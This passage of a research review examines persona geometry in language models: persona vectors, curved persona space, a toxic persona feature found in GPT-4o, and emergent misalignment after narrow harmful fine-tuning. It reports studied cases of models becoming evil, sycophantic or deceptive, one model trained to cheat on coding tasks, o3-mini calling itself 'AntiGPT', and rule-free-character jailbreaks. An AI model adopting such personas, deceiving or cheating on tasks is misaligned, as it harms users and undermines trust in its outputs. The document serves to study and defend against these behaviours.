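Inversion may have worked here because of how the researchers trained the adapters. A teacher model wrote a preferred and a rejected answer to each question, and the researchers trained the model towards the first and away from the second. This should largely cancel out whatever the two answers had in common, as subtracting means does when researchers compute a persona vector. The amplifiers and suppressors did point in opposite directions in the weights, whereas all of Sun and colleagues' vectors pointed partly in the same direction.

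The adapters' effects were approximately additive. When the researchers gave Llama 3.1 8B both a conscientiousness suppressor and an extraversion amplifier, those two traits scored close to what each adapter produced alone, but the effects on the other three traits were harder to predict. General knowledge performance tended to decline once the total strength of five adapters exceeded about 2, close to the limit Sun and colleagues found in the same model. The training also had effects unrelated to the intended traits. A control adapter, meant to leave all five traits unchanged, affected how often the model wrongly apologised almost as much as the agreeableness amplifier did.

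Adding traits together may work less well as the number of traits grows. *Post draft (rewrite, 2026-09-08)* (2026), an unsigned and unpublished follow-up, reports that the effects of mixtures on behaviour are not additive, and that all the adapters share one direction that turns advice into in-character, first-person speech. Its companion page, *Personality in weight space*, describes 134 trait adapters for Qwen3.5-4B. This is weak evidence until someone publishes and checks it, but a shared direction would fit Sun and colleagues' explanation for why subtraction failed.

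### A curved map of personas

Xu and colleagues see overlapping traits, ceilings and failed combinations as signs that the space is curved. To map it, they took 500 literary characters and about 1,500 short descriptions of people, covering professions, demographic groups and values. They used each as a system prompt for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, and asked 40 questions about situations such as finding $500 in a hotel hallway. To turn each persona into one point, they recorded the activation at the last token of each answer, subtracted the activation from a run without a persona, and averaged over the questions.

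The researchers then defined a distance that depends on how personas vary locally. Around each point xᵢ, they found the main directions v₁, v₂, … in which its nearest neighbours differ from it, and the variance λ₁, λ₂, … along each. The length of a small step u is

‖u‖ = √( Σₐ (u·vₐ)² / (λₐ + ε) )

where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. This is the local metric. Suppose neighbouring personas have a variance of 4 in formality and 1 in cruelty. Ignoring ε, a step of 2 in formality has a length of 2/√4 = 1, while the same step in cruelty has a length of 2. Differences that are rare among similar personas therefore count for more.

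To measure longer distances, Xu and colleagues linked each persona to its nearest neighbours and gave each link a length, the average of the local metrics at its two ends. The geodesic distance between two personas is the length of the shortest route along these links, like the distance between two cities measured over the Earth's surface rather than through it.

Ollivier–Ricci curvature compares two personas' neighbourhoods with the personas themselves:

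Ric(xᵢ, xⱼ) = 1 − W₁(μᵢ, μⱼ) / d(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here d is the geodesic distance, and W₁ is the average distance the neighbours of xᵢ have to move to become the neighbours of xⱼ. If two personas are 10 apart and their neighbours have to move 8 on average, the curvature is 0.2. If the neighbours have to move 12, it is −0.2. Positive curvature means that neighbourhoods are closer together than their centres, as on a sphere, and negative curvature means that they are further apart, as on a saddle. Professional personas such as teachers and engineers tended to have positive curvature, while fictional characters tended to have negative curvature.

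### Which distance predicts behaviour

If geodesic distance describes persona space better than straight-line distance does, it should better predict which personas behave alike. The researchers tested this with 150 new questions, 48 of them multiple-choice. They scored how similarly any two personas behaved by comparing their choices and the meaning of their written answers, then built 10,000 triplets. Each triplet contained an anchor persona, one from the 5% that behaved most like it, and one from the 20% that behaved least like it. A distance measure gets a triplet right if it puts the similar persona closer to the anchor, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

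In Llama, geodesic distance was right for 68.2% of triplets and straight-line distance for 62.1%. Two other measures show which features of the geodesic contributed:

| | Straight line | Route through neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| All directions count equally | 62.1% | 65.8% |
| Rare differences count for more | 64.3% | 68.2% |

Rescaling the directions alone added 2.2 points, and following the graph alone added 3.7. Doing both added 6.1 points, close to the sum of the two. The combined gain was 5.5 points in Qwen and 5.1 in Mistral. In Llama it was 5.0 points on just the multiple-choice questions, so the gain doesn't depend on how the researchers compared written answers.

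The gain is consistent but modest. Geodesic distance removed about a sixth of the errors, but it still got nearly a third of the triplets wrong, even though the two candidates behaved very differently. Some of these errors may come from wrong labels, since human annotators agreed with the labels on only 86% of the 200 triplets they checked, but many come from the map. Xu and colleagues also chose the layer and other settings by their triplet scores on a separate set of personas, which may have favoured their own measure.

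### Steering along the curve

To steer a model from one persona to another, the researchers found the shortest route between them, smoothed it into a curve γ and added points along it to the activations:

h ← h + α · s(t) · γ(t)/‖γ(t)‖

Here t runs from 0 at one persona to 1 at the other, s(t) changes the length of the added vector gradually between the lengths at the two ends, and α sets the overall strength. They compared this with other paths on 50 pairs whose geodesic distance was especially large relative to the straight-line distance. Coherence measures how similar in meaning a persona's responses are over 20 turns. Smoothness is the share of small steps along the path in which a Big Five trait moves towards its final level. The results for Llama were:

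| Path | Coherence | Smoothness |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 0.58 | 0.52 |
| Arc around the origin | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Unsmoothed route through neighbours | 0.67 | 0.58 |
| Geodesic | 0.72 | 0.69 |

Along the straight line, coherence fell from 0.72 at both ends to a low of 0.43 at the midpoint, compared with 0.66 at the geodesic's midpoint. The straight line's smoothness was 0.52, about what random movement would produce. This may differ from the steady scaling of single traits because the steps here were small and two personas may barely differ on some traits.

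Three annotators rated how natural the characters seemed on a scale from 1 to 5. For these pairs, they gave geodesic steering 3.91 and straight-line steering 3.18. For pairs where the two paths nearly coincide, the ratings were 3.72 and 3.65. These ratings are the best evidence that the geodesic midpoints are real improvements, because a character could also get a high coherence score by giving bland, similar answers to everything.

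However, the calm professional between the paediatrician and the lawyer may be a third character that the model could already write as, rather than a blend of the two. The unsmoothed route, which passes from one persona in the pool to the next, produced nearly two thirds of the gain in coherence. On this reading, intermediate personas are coherent where the model already has a suitable character, and a straight line fails when it passes through a gap between characters.

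### How strong is the case for curvature?

Better steering along the graph supports staying near known personas, but it isn't specific evidence that the space is curved. If personas lay on a flat sheet with a hole in it, the shortest route through neighbouring personas would still go around the hole, and straight lines across it would give poor results.

The sample is also very sparse. A grid with only two points along each of 20 dimensions would need more than a million points, and the researchers had 2,000. They linked each persona in Llama to roughly 115 others, or about 6% of the pool, so its "neighbours" may be quite different from it. Changing the number of neighbours lowered the triplet score by at most 1.4 points, which suggests the ranking of distances is fairly robust, but the local measurements of curvature could still be inaccurate.

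Xu and colleagues tested their method on a sphere and on a Swiss roll, a flat sheet rolled into a spiral. Their distance estimates correlated with the true distances at 0.92 and 0.94. But each surface had two dimensions and 5,000 points, and the researchers checked distances and dimensions, not curvature. The Swiss roll is curved in the sense that routes along it are longer than straight lines through it, but its Ricci curvature is zero because it unrolls without stretching. The success of geodesic distance could therefore show at most that persona space bends as the Swiss roll does, not that its curvature is positive in some places and negative in others.

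Uneven sampling might create the appearance of curvature. To check, the researchers sorted personas into five groups by how crowded their surroundings were, and found that curvature still differed between types of persona within each group. In Llama, the correlation between curvature and crowding was only 0.08. But the paper also describes professional personas as dense and positively curved, and fictional ones as sparse and negatively curved. That would suggest a clear correlation, so the two findings are hard to reconcile. Professional and fictional personas also came largely from different collections, so differences in how the descriptions were written could have contributed to the difference in curvature.

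The pattern could also come from clusters of similar professionals in a flat space. Links within a cluster tend to have positive curvature and links between clusters negative curvature, which is why researchers use Ricci curvature to find communities in networks. Such clusters would be relevant to whether personas have separate regions, but a map with one average point per persona can't show how much individual responses overlap.

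The choice of metric also makes the ratio of geodesic to straight-line distance ambiguous. Xu and colleagues interpret a high ratio as a sign that the space bends between two personas, but their formulas give geodesic distance in local standard deviations and straight-line distance in units of activation. In the earlier example, a step of 2 has a geodesic length of 1 for formality and 2 for cruelty, so the ratio differs even if the space is flat. Some of the pairs where geodesic steering helped most may differ in unusual ways, with no bend between them.

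It is also unclear how much the graph contributes without the rescaled metric. In a separate test, replacing the local metric with ordinary distance reduced Llama's score to 63.8%, but the main comparison gives 65.8% for what seems to be almost the same method. The graph's own contribution would be 3.7 points with the higher score and 1.7 with the lower one.

### What the number of dimensions means

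Xu and colleagues estimate that persona space has between 15 and 23 dimensions, depending on the model, layer and method. One method measures how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance. In two dimensions, doubling the radius quadruples the number of neighbours, and in d dimensions it multiplies the number by 2ᵈ. The other method counts the directions around each point in which neighbours vary more than random noise would explain. The two methods' estimates differed by at most two dimensions.

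Intrinsic dimension is the number of independent ways to move from a typical point, including ways that account for little variance. It differs from the component count for Lu and colleagues' roles, which is the number of straight directions needed to explain a chosen share of the variance (four to 19 for 70%).

Either estimate can be larger. A circle has one intrinsic dimension, since one can only move along it, but describing it takes two straight directions. Conversely, if personas varied in 20 independent ways, four with a variance of 10 and 16 with a variance of 1, the top four components would explain 40/56, or 71%, of the variance, even though the space is flat and has 20 dimensions. The difference between the two estimates therefore isn't evidence of curvature. The studies also used different models, personas and ways of averaging.

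### Whether training would reach these midpoints

In all these experiments, the researchers built the intermediate persona after extracting or training its components separately. None fine-tuned a model on both characters at once to see whether it would adopt the same intermediate persona. The calm professional shows that a coherent character can exist between the paediatrician and the lawyer, but not that training on both would produce it.

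The training loss gives some reason to doubt that training on both sources would produce a moderate character. The paediatrician defers to the critic and the lawyer fights back, so a model that always wrote the moderate answer would give a low probability to every answer in the data, even if each conversation has only one answer. The moderate character would fit the data only if the two sources already overlapped, for instance because the lawyer was sometimes conciliatory.

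A limited form of fine-tuning might still produce an intermediate persona. If an adapter could only add one fixed vector at every token, as in the simple case that Beckmann and Butlin describe, it could not switch between separate vectors for two characters. It might instead learn a compromise between them, which would not necessarily be a coherent character. For example, at the straight-line midpoint between the paediatrician and the lawyer, the model contradicted itself within a single answer.

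## Comparisons of models before and after fine-tuning

Researchers compare a model before and after fine-tuning by giving it the same prompts each time and subtracting one set of activations from the other. If fine-tuning only added one fixed vector at every token, this difference would be the same everywhere, so the comparison shows how close real fine-tuning comes to that. Most of these comparisons use data with one harmful trait rather than a mixture of characters, but they can still show whether training shifts activations only for the Assistant, shifts them for every character the model can write as, or makes the characters harder to tell apart.

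### Shifts along a persona vector

Suppose a model's average activation on some prompts is a before training and a′ afterwards. The shift is Δ = a′ − a, and its projection onto a persona vector v is

Δ·v / ‖v‖

The cosine similarity between Δ and v measures how closely the direction of the shift matches v, regardless of the shift's size. With a sarcasm vector of (3, 4), shifts of (2, 1) and (6, −2) both move the model by 2 towards sarcasm. But the cosine is 0.89 for the first shift and 0.32 for the second, because the second consists mostly of changes unrelated to sarcasm.

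Anthropic suggests tracking persona vectors during training to warn when a trait is developing. Chen and colleagues, whose experiments Anthropic summarised, trained Qwen 2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on datasets that make models evil, sycophantic or prone to making up facts. Some of the data didn't show these traits openly. For example, training on a dataset of maths problems with wrong answers produced all three.

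The same vectors can help predict a shift before any training. A useful score has to compare the training answers with those the model would already give, because a model that flatters everyone has little to learn from flattering examples. One can write such a score as

d = (1/n) Σ (aᵢ − bᵢ)·v / ‖v‖

where aᵢ is the untrained model's activation on the i-th training answer, bᵢ is its activation on its own answer to the same question, and n is the number of examples. Anthropic calls its estimate of how much a sample will strengthen a trait the projection difference. It reports that this method predicted well which datasets would induce which traits.

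Chen and colleagues also tried the method on a public collection of real chats. Models trained on the highest-scoring samples showed more of the trait than models trained on random samples, and those trained on the lowest-scoring samples typically showed less. This held even after a language model removed the samples that openly displayed the trait. Some of the remaining high-scoring samples were hard to spot by reading, such as requests for romantic role-play, which activated the sycophancy vector. Because this test used the most extreme samples, it is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size in an ordinary dataset.

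Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, report a similar relationship in Qwen2.5-14B, where examples with a larger projection difference on the evil vector led to stronger evil expression. However, they use "projection difference" to mean the difference between the fine-tuned model's activations and the original model's, so it can help explain a change after training but can't predict one beforehand.

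### The toxic persona feature in GPT-4o

A persona vector measures only a trait that researchers chose in advance. Wang and colleagues instead searched GPT-4o for whatever had changed most during fine-tuning. Like Danilov and colleagues, they used a sparse autoencoder to break activations down into features. The autoencoder had 2.1 million features, at most 64 of which could be active at one token. They trained it on activations from the middle layer of GPT-4o's base model, collected on pretraining text.

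They then compared the chat model before and after fine-tuning, a method called model diffing:

1. They computed each feature's average activation on 44 test prompts in both versions of the model.
2. They ranked the features by how much they had increased, averaged over nine models. One model had trained on insecure code and the others on obviously wrong advice in fields such as health, law and car maintenance.
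3. They steered the original GPT-4o with each of the top 1,000 features and kept the 40 that caused the most misalignment. After adjusting the strength for each feature so that no more than 10% of answers were incoherent, they selected the ten strongest.
4. They subtracted these features from the misaligned models to check that misalignment fell.
5. They read the texts on which each feature was most active.

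The feature with the strongest effect was tenth in the ranking. Wang and colleagues named it the toxic persona feature. In web text, it was most active on quotes from morally questionable characters. In chats, it was most active on jailbreaks, especially those that ask the model to become a character without rules. When one such jailbreak was compared with one ordinary prompt, the feature was more active on the jailbreak 96% of the time. Adding the feature to the original GPT-4o produced a comically evil character who wished for control over everyone's lives.

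The rise in the toxic persona feature separated every misaligned model from every aligned one in the main comparison. This is weaker evidence because the researchers had picked the feature partly for rising in nine of the misaligned models. A model trained to cheat on coding tasks provides more independent evidence. It scored 0% on the main misalignment test, but the feature had risen, and other tests showed that the model had become more deceptive.

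Wang and colleagues also examined why training would strengthen the feature. They added it to the original model without fine-tuning and measured the loss on each dataset. The loss fell on all the incorrect advice and rose on almost all the correct advice. A more toxic character is more likely to give the incorrect advice in the data, so strengthening that character reduces the loss quickly. The model then becomes broadly misaligned because it also takes on the character's other behavior.

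Reinforcement learning can also cause misalignment, even though it gives the model only a numerical reward and no text to imitate. When the researchers rewarded o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, for inaccurate answers, it became misaligned and sometimes referred to itself in its written reasoning as a character such as "AntiGPT". This suggests that the misaligned personas were already available and that training only had to select them.

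But the toxic persona is only part of the change. Several of the other nine features represent sarcasm or satire, and each feature has different effects. The toxic persona feature increased illegal suggestions but not factual errors, while a satire feature did cause factual errors. Obviously wrong advice tended to activate satire features, and subtly wrong advice activated a feature for understatement. No fine-tuned model's pattern of bad behaviour matched the pattern produced by any single feature. The datasets seem to have produced several related personas.

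The method also favours the conclusion that these characters already existed. Because the autoencoder learned its features from the base model, it can represent a change only as a combination of features the base model had. If fine-tuning had created a new character, it would have appeared as a mixture of old ones.

### What happens to the Assistant's features

A model that adopts a new persona might also lose its old one. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* (December 2025) examined the features that decreased most after training on bad advice. The feature that decreased most is most active on explanatory web text that resembles ChatGPT's usual tone. In chats, it is most active at the marker that opens each Assistant message. Steering the misaligned models with this feature reduced misalignment to below 1% in every model, with fewer than 1% of answers incoherent.

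Subtracting such features from the original model had a much smaller effect, and many of those that best restored alignment had only a limited ability to cause misalignment. Subtracting the main Assistant feature mostly made the answers more creative and whimsical. OpenAI therefore describes the toxic features as actively causing misalignment and the Assistant features as protecting against it.

This fits Lu and colleagues' finding that the harm also depends on which character replaces the Assistant. OpenAI speculates that adopting any new persona involves suppressing the default one, but has so far tested this only with misaligned personas. Such suppression wouldn't show that the two personas have separate regions, since movement along a continuum could also strengthen some features and weaken others.

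### Whether different data lead to the same persona

If several harmful datasets select the same character, models trained on them should change in similar ways. Soligo and colleagues (2025) found similar directions, which would fit this. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) traces misalignment in three fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-3B to particular attention heads, the units that bring in information from earlier tokens. Several head locations recurred across the models. Replacing the contributions of five heads in each model with those of the original model reduced misalignment more than doing the same to other heads in the same layers. At three shared locations, activations from one fine-tuned model could also substitute for another's. All three models started from the same weights, so the overlap doesn't show that models with different origins would converge.

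In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) extracted a persona vector for misalignment from one Qwen2.5 model and added it to another that shared only its pretraining with the first. The second model then gave misaligned answers 2.83% of the time, compared with about 1.1% when they added random directions. The direction evidently represents something similar in both models, but it produced fewer than two more misaligned answers per hundred than random directions did.

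In a model trained on openly harmful advice, removing the model's own persona direction reduced misaligned answers from 21% to 10%, so about half of the misalignment didn't depend on that direction.

Drake and Eberstadt also found that persona directions from the base and chat versions of Qwen2.5-32B had a cosine similarity of about 0.80. But activations vary much more along some directions than others, which can give even unrelated vectors a high cosine similarity. After the researchers rescaled the activations to vary equally in all directions, the similarity fell to about 0.31. Unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions would have a similarity close to 0, so the two models' persona directions are still related. The evidence supports a partly shared group of directions better than a single universal "evil" axis.

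### How the training method changes the result

Whether a model adopts the misaligned persona can depend on how much of the model can change during training. Drake and Eberstadt trained Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code with LoRA adapters of different ranks and with full fine-tuning.

| Training method | Misaligned answers | Cosine between the shift and the persona direction |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 1 | 10.4% | 0.17 |
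| LoRA, rank 32 | 5.1% | 0.11 |
| LoRA, rank 64 | 1.3% | 0.05 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.3% | −0.10 |

Their explanation is that a low-rank adapter has too little capacity to learn the narrow skill of writing insecure code, so strengthening an existing character who would write such code is an easier way to reduce the loss. With more capacity, the model can learn the skill without strengthening the character. Soligo and colleagues (2026) similarly describe broad misalignment as the solution with the lower loss. Drake and Eberstadt measured how much the persona direction affects the loss on four harmful datasets, and these measurements correctly ranked the datasets by how much misalignment each caused. A random ranking of four datasets would be correct one time in 24.

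Capacity doesn't fully explain these results. Full fine-tuning on bad medical advice made the same model misaligned in about 22% of answers, and Wang and colleagues' GPT-4o became misaligned after full fine-tuning on insecure code. Qwen models with 7 and 14 billion parameters were misaligned in at most about 2% of answers at every LoRA rank. Drake and Eberstadt propose that the distance between the training task and the persona also matters. Openly harmful advice is close to what a malicious character would say, so even a model with plenty of capacity adopts that persona.

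Full fine-tuning on secure code moved the model away from the misaligned persona nearly as much as fine-tuning on the harmful data did, so the negative cosine comes from the method and not from the harmful data.

These results suggest that an adapter's rank could affect whether a model trained on two characters blends them. A low-rank adapter may only be able to move the whole model in a few directions, while full fine-tuning has more capacity to learn separate behaviour for separate prompts. None of these experiments tested this, because each dataset had only one kind of answer.

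Steering during training provides more evidence that part of what a model learns in fine-tuning resembles an added vector. Anthropic reports that adding the vector for an unwanted trait during training made models acquire less of that trait, with little or no loss on a general knowledge test. If the vector already makes training answers that show the trait more likely, the weights don't need to change to have that effect.

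The reverse also seems to hold. When Drake and Eberstadt steered a model away from the misaligned persona while it trained on bad medical advice, misaligned answers rose from about 24% to 50%. Steering with random vectors didn't raise the rate. Based on this result, they warn against removing persona directions as a general remedy. Anthropic's explanation predicts the increase, since training would have to push harder towards the persona to make up for the steering.

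### Why the change is coherent

Su and colleagues argue that training a model on wrong answers changes a latent variable, a hidden quantity that influences many answers at once, rather than producing scattered mistakes. They call this variable "character" and use "persona" only for what users see when the character is active.

To test the idea, they took questions about health, careers and car maintenance and had GPT-5 answer them as an evil, a sycophantic or a hallucinating assistant. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B on these answers, with 6,000 per domain for each character. For comparison, they used Wang and colleagues' incorrect advice, which contains errors but no deliberate character. GPT-4.1-mini judged how strongly the fine-tuned models showed each trait. Instead of taking the judge's single most likely score, they used its average over the possible scores s from 0 to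 100:

trait expression = Σ s·pₛ / Σ pₛ

where pₛ is the probability the judge gave to each score.

The evil data produced much more misalignment than the incorrect advice, which produced almost none. The traits also appeared in domains outside the training data, though the evil trait was weaker there than the other two. Scores on a general knowledge test fell after training on the incorrect advice but hardly changed after training on the evil data, so the evil models had changed their behavior without becoming less capable.

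This is good evidence that a model can learn a disposition separately from factual errors. It is weaker as an explanation of emergent misalignment, which is puzzling because the data show no obvious character. Su and colleagues instructed GPT-5 to express malice in every answer, so a model that picked up malice only had to extend it to other topics. In emergent misalignment, a model trained on careless code can express a wish to rule the world. Su and colleagues also had a near-zero result for incorrect advice, while Wang and colleagues found that the same kind of data caused broad misalignment in GPT-4o. Smaller models may be less likely to infer a character from errors alone, but the training settings and judges also differed.

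### One shift for every role

A change in the Assistant could leave the other characters unchanged, or it could affect them too. A 2026 study of role vectors calls the first possibility role miscasting and the second persona corruption. In role miscasting, the model writes as a bad character in situations where it used to write as the Assistant. In persona corruption, every character becomes worse, so a librarian or a poet would also give more harmful answers.

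The researchers extracted role vectors from Qwen, Llama and Gemma models before and after narrow fine-tuning, with 48 to 200 roles per model family. If a role's vector moves by δᵣ, the average over n roles is δ̄, and the share of the total squared movement that this average accounts for is

n‖δ̄‖² / Σ‖δᵣ‖²

In the fine-tuned models, the shift common to all roles accounted for most of the movement, compared with about 1% if the roles had moved independently at random. Every role moved at least partly in the same direction. This looks like persona corruption, and it is close to the effect of adding one fixed vector at every token.

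But a control model that had stayed aligned after narrow fine-tuning moved in the same way. A common shift therefore seems to be a normal result of fine-tuning. Drake and Eberstadt's measurements support this reading. They computed the direction from the base version of Qwen2.5-32B to the chat version, then measured how far fine-tuning moved the chat model back along it. The cosine was between −0.75 and −0.80 after training on either secure or insecure code, with LoRA or full fine-tuning. Squaring these values shows that this direction accounts for 56% to 64% of the squared shift. The misaligned persona direction, with a cosine of 0.11 after LoRA training on insecure code, accounts for about 1%. Most of what fine-tuning changes may have little to do with the persona it produces. (The researchers trained with plain text instead of the usual chat format, which could itself have made the model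 more like its base version.)

Misalignment was more closely related to how the Assistant moved relative to the other roles. The study measured each role's movement along the original Assistant Axis and subtracted the median movement of all roles to get that role's excess. If the median role moved 2 units away from the Assistant end and the Assistant moved 5, the Assistant's excess would be −3. If all roles moved equally, its excess would be zero. Within each model family, the models in which the Assistant had the most negative excess were also the most misaligned, a pattern that looks more like role miscasting.

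Other results don't fit either explanation neatly. Steering against the common shift reduced misalignment in the Qwen models and worked better than steering against the default persona's excess movement, even though misalignment tracked the excess. The same steering failed in Llama, where the common shift didn't point from aligned answers towards misaligned ones. If corruption were the main cause, models with a more harmful Assistant should also have more harmful characters, but the average rate of misaligned answers across roles wasn't significantly correlated with the default Assistant's rate. However, asking for a role adds instructions to the prompt, which could themselves affect the rate of harmful answers.

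Each family had only three to five fine-tuned models, and with three models a perfect ranking would occur by chance one time in six. Only the Qwen family had enough models for a significance test. The researchers correlated many geometric measures with misalignment at several depths, but no result remained significant after correction for the number of comparisons. Gemma was the only fully fine-tuned model, so any difference between its results and the others' could come from either the model family or the training method.

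### Whether the characters stay distinct

A common shift can change how every character behaves without bringing any two of them closer together. If roles at (1, 2) and (4, 6) both move by (−2, 1), they end up at (−1, 3) and (2, 7), and the difference between them is still (3, 4). In general,

(rᵢ + t) − (rⱼ + t) = rᵢ − rⱼ

The Assistant Axis also stays the same, because it is the difference between the Assistant and the average role, and both have moved by t. Only positions measured from a fixed point change. An activation capping limit set before fine-tuning could then be in the wrong place, even though the Assistant's position relative to the other characters has not changed.

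The role study found almost exactly this pattern for emotions, whose vectors moved together and kept their relative positions. The role vectors moved less uniformly. A common shift can account for most of the movement and still leave large differences between roles. If it accounted for 80%, a role would typically deviate from it by half the shift's length (√(0.2/0.8) = 0.5). How much this changes the roles' relative positions depends on how far apart they were to begin with.

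*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* makes a stronger claim, that harmful fine-tuning damages a model's ability to keep characters distinct and consistent. The researchers had models answer 30 questions about morality as each of 100 personas, such as a tour guide who specialises in Himalayan plants. The models answered each question ten times, with a rating from 0 to 5. After training on insecure code, 73% of GPT-4o's answers were at one end of the scale, up from 19% before training. After training on secure code, 48% were.

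A persona's answers to the same question also became less consistent. Robustness, defined as 1 divided by the average standard deviation of repeated answers, fell by 75% on average across four models, so the variation grew roughly fourfold. Training on secure code lowered robustness by 60%, so much of the instability comes from fine-tuning in general.

The differences between personas' average answers grew by 37% to 112%, depending on the model. Extreme answers can produce this result, since two personas who would have answered 2 and 3 are much further apart if they answer 0 and 5. Extreme answers can also make a persona less consistent across repetitions, because switching between 0 and 5 creates more variation than switching between 2 and 3. "Collapse" here therefore means that the characters lose nuance and consistency, not that they merge.

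Some of GPT-4o's answers changed almost completely when the same question was repeated. The highest and lowest ratings were at least four points apart for 109 of 3,000 combinations of persona and question, compared with two after secure-code training and none before training. A mixture of personas could cause these changes, but so could one character with no firm view, and a single rating per conversation isn't enough to tell which.

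The questionnaires also give a reason to doubt that training on insecure code simply selects a toxic character. When the original models played eight toxic characters, including a corrupt gang enforcer and a cult lieutenant, they rated care and fairness low. The models trained on insecure code still rated both highly, and they rated loyalty, authority and purity higher than before training. However, the questionnaires measure only stated values, and the risk-taking experiments by Kocielnik and colleagues showed that a model's description of itself can differ from its behavior.

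To look for the same damage in the activations, the researchers gave Qwen3-235B prompts for 1,000 personas and recorded its state at the end of each prompt. They then calculated the participation ratio, which estimates how many directions the differences between personas are spread over:

PR = (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ²

Each λᵢ is the variance along one principal component. Two components with a variance of 4 each give 64/32 = 2. If the variances are 7 and 1, the result is 64/50 = 1.28, because most of the variation lies along one direction. Shifting all personas by the same vector doesn't change this measure, nor does moving them all further apart by the same factor.

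At the final layer, insecure-code training reduced the participation ratio by 10.5%, about 7 percentage points more than secure-code training did. Averaged over all layers, the difference was half a percentage point. The comparison used one training run per dataset. Qwen3's coherence score on open-ended answers also fell from 99 out of 100 to 51 after insecure-code training and to 46 after secure-code training. Its general knowledge did not decline significantly, but the change in geometry could still reflect damage broader than the loss of distinct characters.

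The role study found the opposite change. The participation ratio rose in every fine-tuned model, including the controls, as did two other estimates of the number of dimensions. The participation ratio doesn't depend on the overall size of the cloud of role vectors, so this rise doesn't necessarily mean that the roles moved further apart. Some of the clouds seemed to expand and others to contract.

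A common shift can't explain this disagreement, because it leaves the participation ratio unchanged, but the studies also measured different things. One recorded activations after a persona prompt and found the clearest fall at the last layer, while the other averaged activations over responses and took its main measurements about 70% of the way through the network. A model could represent the instructions for its characters along fewer directions and still write responses that differ along more. The studies also used different models and training runs. It will remain unclear whether harmful training reduces the variety of characters inside a model until someone applies both procedures to the same fine-tuned models.

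### Overlapping features as a rival explanation

Misalignment might also spread without the model selecting a character. Neural networks can represent more features than they have dimensions by using overlapping directions, which is called superposition. Strengthening one feature therefore partly strengthens others that point in similar directions. For example, if the feature for insecure code points along (1, 0) and a feature for malice points along (0.6, 0.8), training that moves activations by 5 along the first also moves them by 3 along the second.

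Minegishi and colleagues (2026), cited by Drake and Eberstadt, found that the closeness of features predicts whether emergent misalignment appears. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* cites a related result by Li and colleagues (2026), in which distance from the centre of the training data, measured before fine-tuning, predicted harmful responses afterwards. Prompting a model to play an evil persona produced a different relationship between distance and harm, which is hard to explain if fine-tuning just switches the model to that persona.

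Wang and colleagues measured loss and found that adding the toxic feature made wrong advice more likely even without training. A persona could explain this result, but so could overlap, if the toxic feature's direction includes part of the direction for wrong advice.

The two explanations may also be compatible. Features for insecure code and malice could be close together because the same kinds of author wrote about both in the pretraining text, and their overlap would then be part of how the model represents that kind of author. The explanations make different predictions about features that overlap for other reasons. If training on one such feature strengthened the other just as much, the geometry would be enough to explain the spread. If misalignment spread only between traits that tend to occur in the same people, the persona explanation would be more convincing.

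## Experiments that vary the make-up of the training data

Most of the fine-tuned models in the previous section learned from only one kind of answer, so they can't show how a persona depends on the proportions of different kinds. Several experiments vary those proportions, usually by mixing harmful answers with harmless ones. Such a mixture differs slightly from a mixture of two characters, because the harmless answers resemble what the model would have written without fine-tuning.

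### Mixing correct and incorrect answers

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on datasets of 6,000 examples, varying only the share of bad answers. One series mixed secure with insecure code, and the other mixed correct health advice with subtly incorrect advice, such as taking aspirin before a sauna to prevent nosebleeds. Good and bad answers were given to the same kinds of question, so the prompt didn't indicate which would follow.

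When trained on health advice, the model began to give misaligned answers to unrelated questions once 25% of the examples were incorrect. With code, this happened only at 75%, and the effect was still mild. The toxic persona feature described in the previous section became substantially more active at much lower percentages. In both series, its activity had already risen at 5%, or 300 bad examples, while the misalignment score was still zero. Wang and colleagues therefore suggest monitoring such features as an early warning. They also found that the model started writing more vulnerable code slightly before it became broadly misaligned.

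The gap between the two curves could arise without the model crossing an internal threshold. The feature's activation is an average, so it can reflect very small changes, while the misalignment score counts an answer only if the grader gives it 4 or 5 on a five-point scale of malice. Suppose the log odds of such an answer rise steadily from −10 with no bad data to −2 with only bad data. The rate of misaligned answers would be 0.03% with 25% bad data, 0.2% with 50%, 1.8% with 75% and 12% with 100%. A steady internal change would then look like a late start, much like the one seen for code.

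The difference between health advice and code is also hard to interpret because training entirely on bad health advice produced more misalignment than training entirely on insecure code. A 25% share of one is therefore not equivalent to a 25% share of the other. For health advice, 25% is not a safe limit either. Wang and colleagues point out that earlier studies of data poisoning changed models' behaviour with much smaller shares.

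### Adding harmless examples to harmful data

Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, looked for a defence for companies that let customers fine-tune their models. They kept all the harmful examples and added harmless ones. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-32B on 5,400 examples of insecure code or of bad legal, medical or security advice, with ordinary chat answers from a public dataset mixed in throughout. The number of added answers ranged from 1% to 50% of the number of harmful examples. Harmful examples made up 95% of the combined data at the 5% level, where 270 answers were added, and two thirds at the 50% level.

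Averaged over the four datasets, these additions reduced the smaller model's rate of misaligned answers to general questions from 18.8% to 10.1% with 1% added, 2.2% with 5% and 0.4% with 50%. But the model still learned the harmful task. On new questions from the domain it had trained on, it gave misaligned answers 35.7% of the time with no additions and 35.3% with 50% added.

A Qwen model trained on data that was two-thirds harmful almost never misbehaved on general questions, while 25% bad health advice was enough to misalign GPT-4o. The subject of the good examples probably explains much of the difference. Wang and colleagues used good answers from the same domain as the bad ones. Kaczér and colleagues used good answers on many other topics, so the Qwen model could have learned a context split with the topic as the cue, giving bad answers about medicine, for example, and normal answers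 about everything else.

The studies also used different models and training methods. Wang and colleagues trained all the weights, while Kaczér and colleagues used LoRA, so the two sets of shares shouldn't be compared directly.

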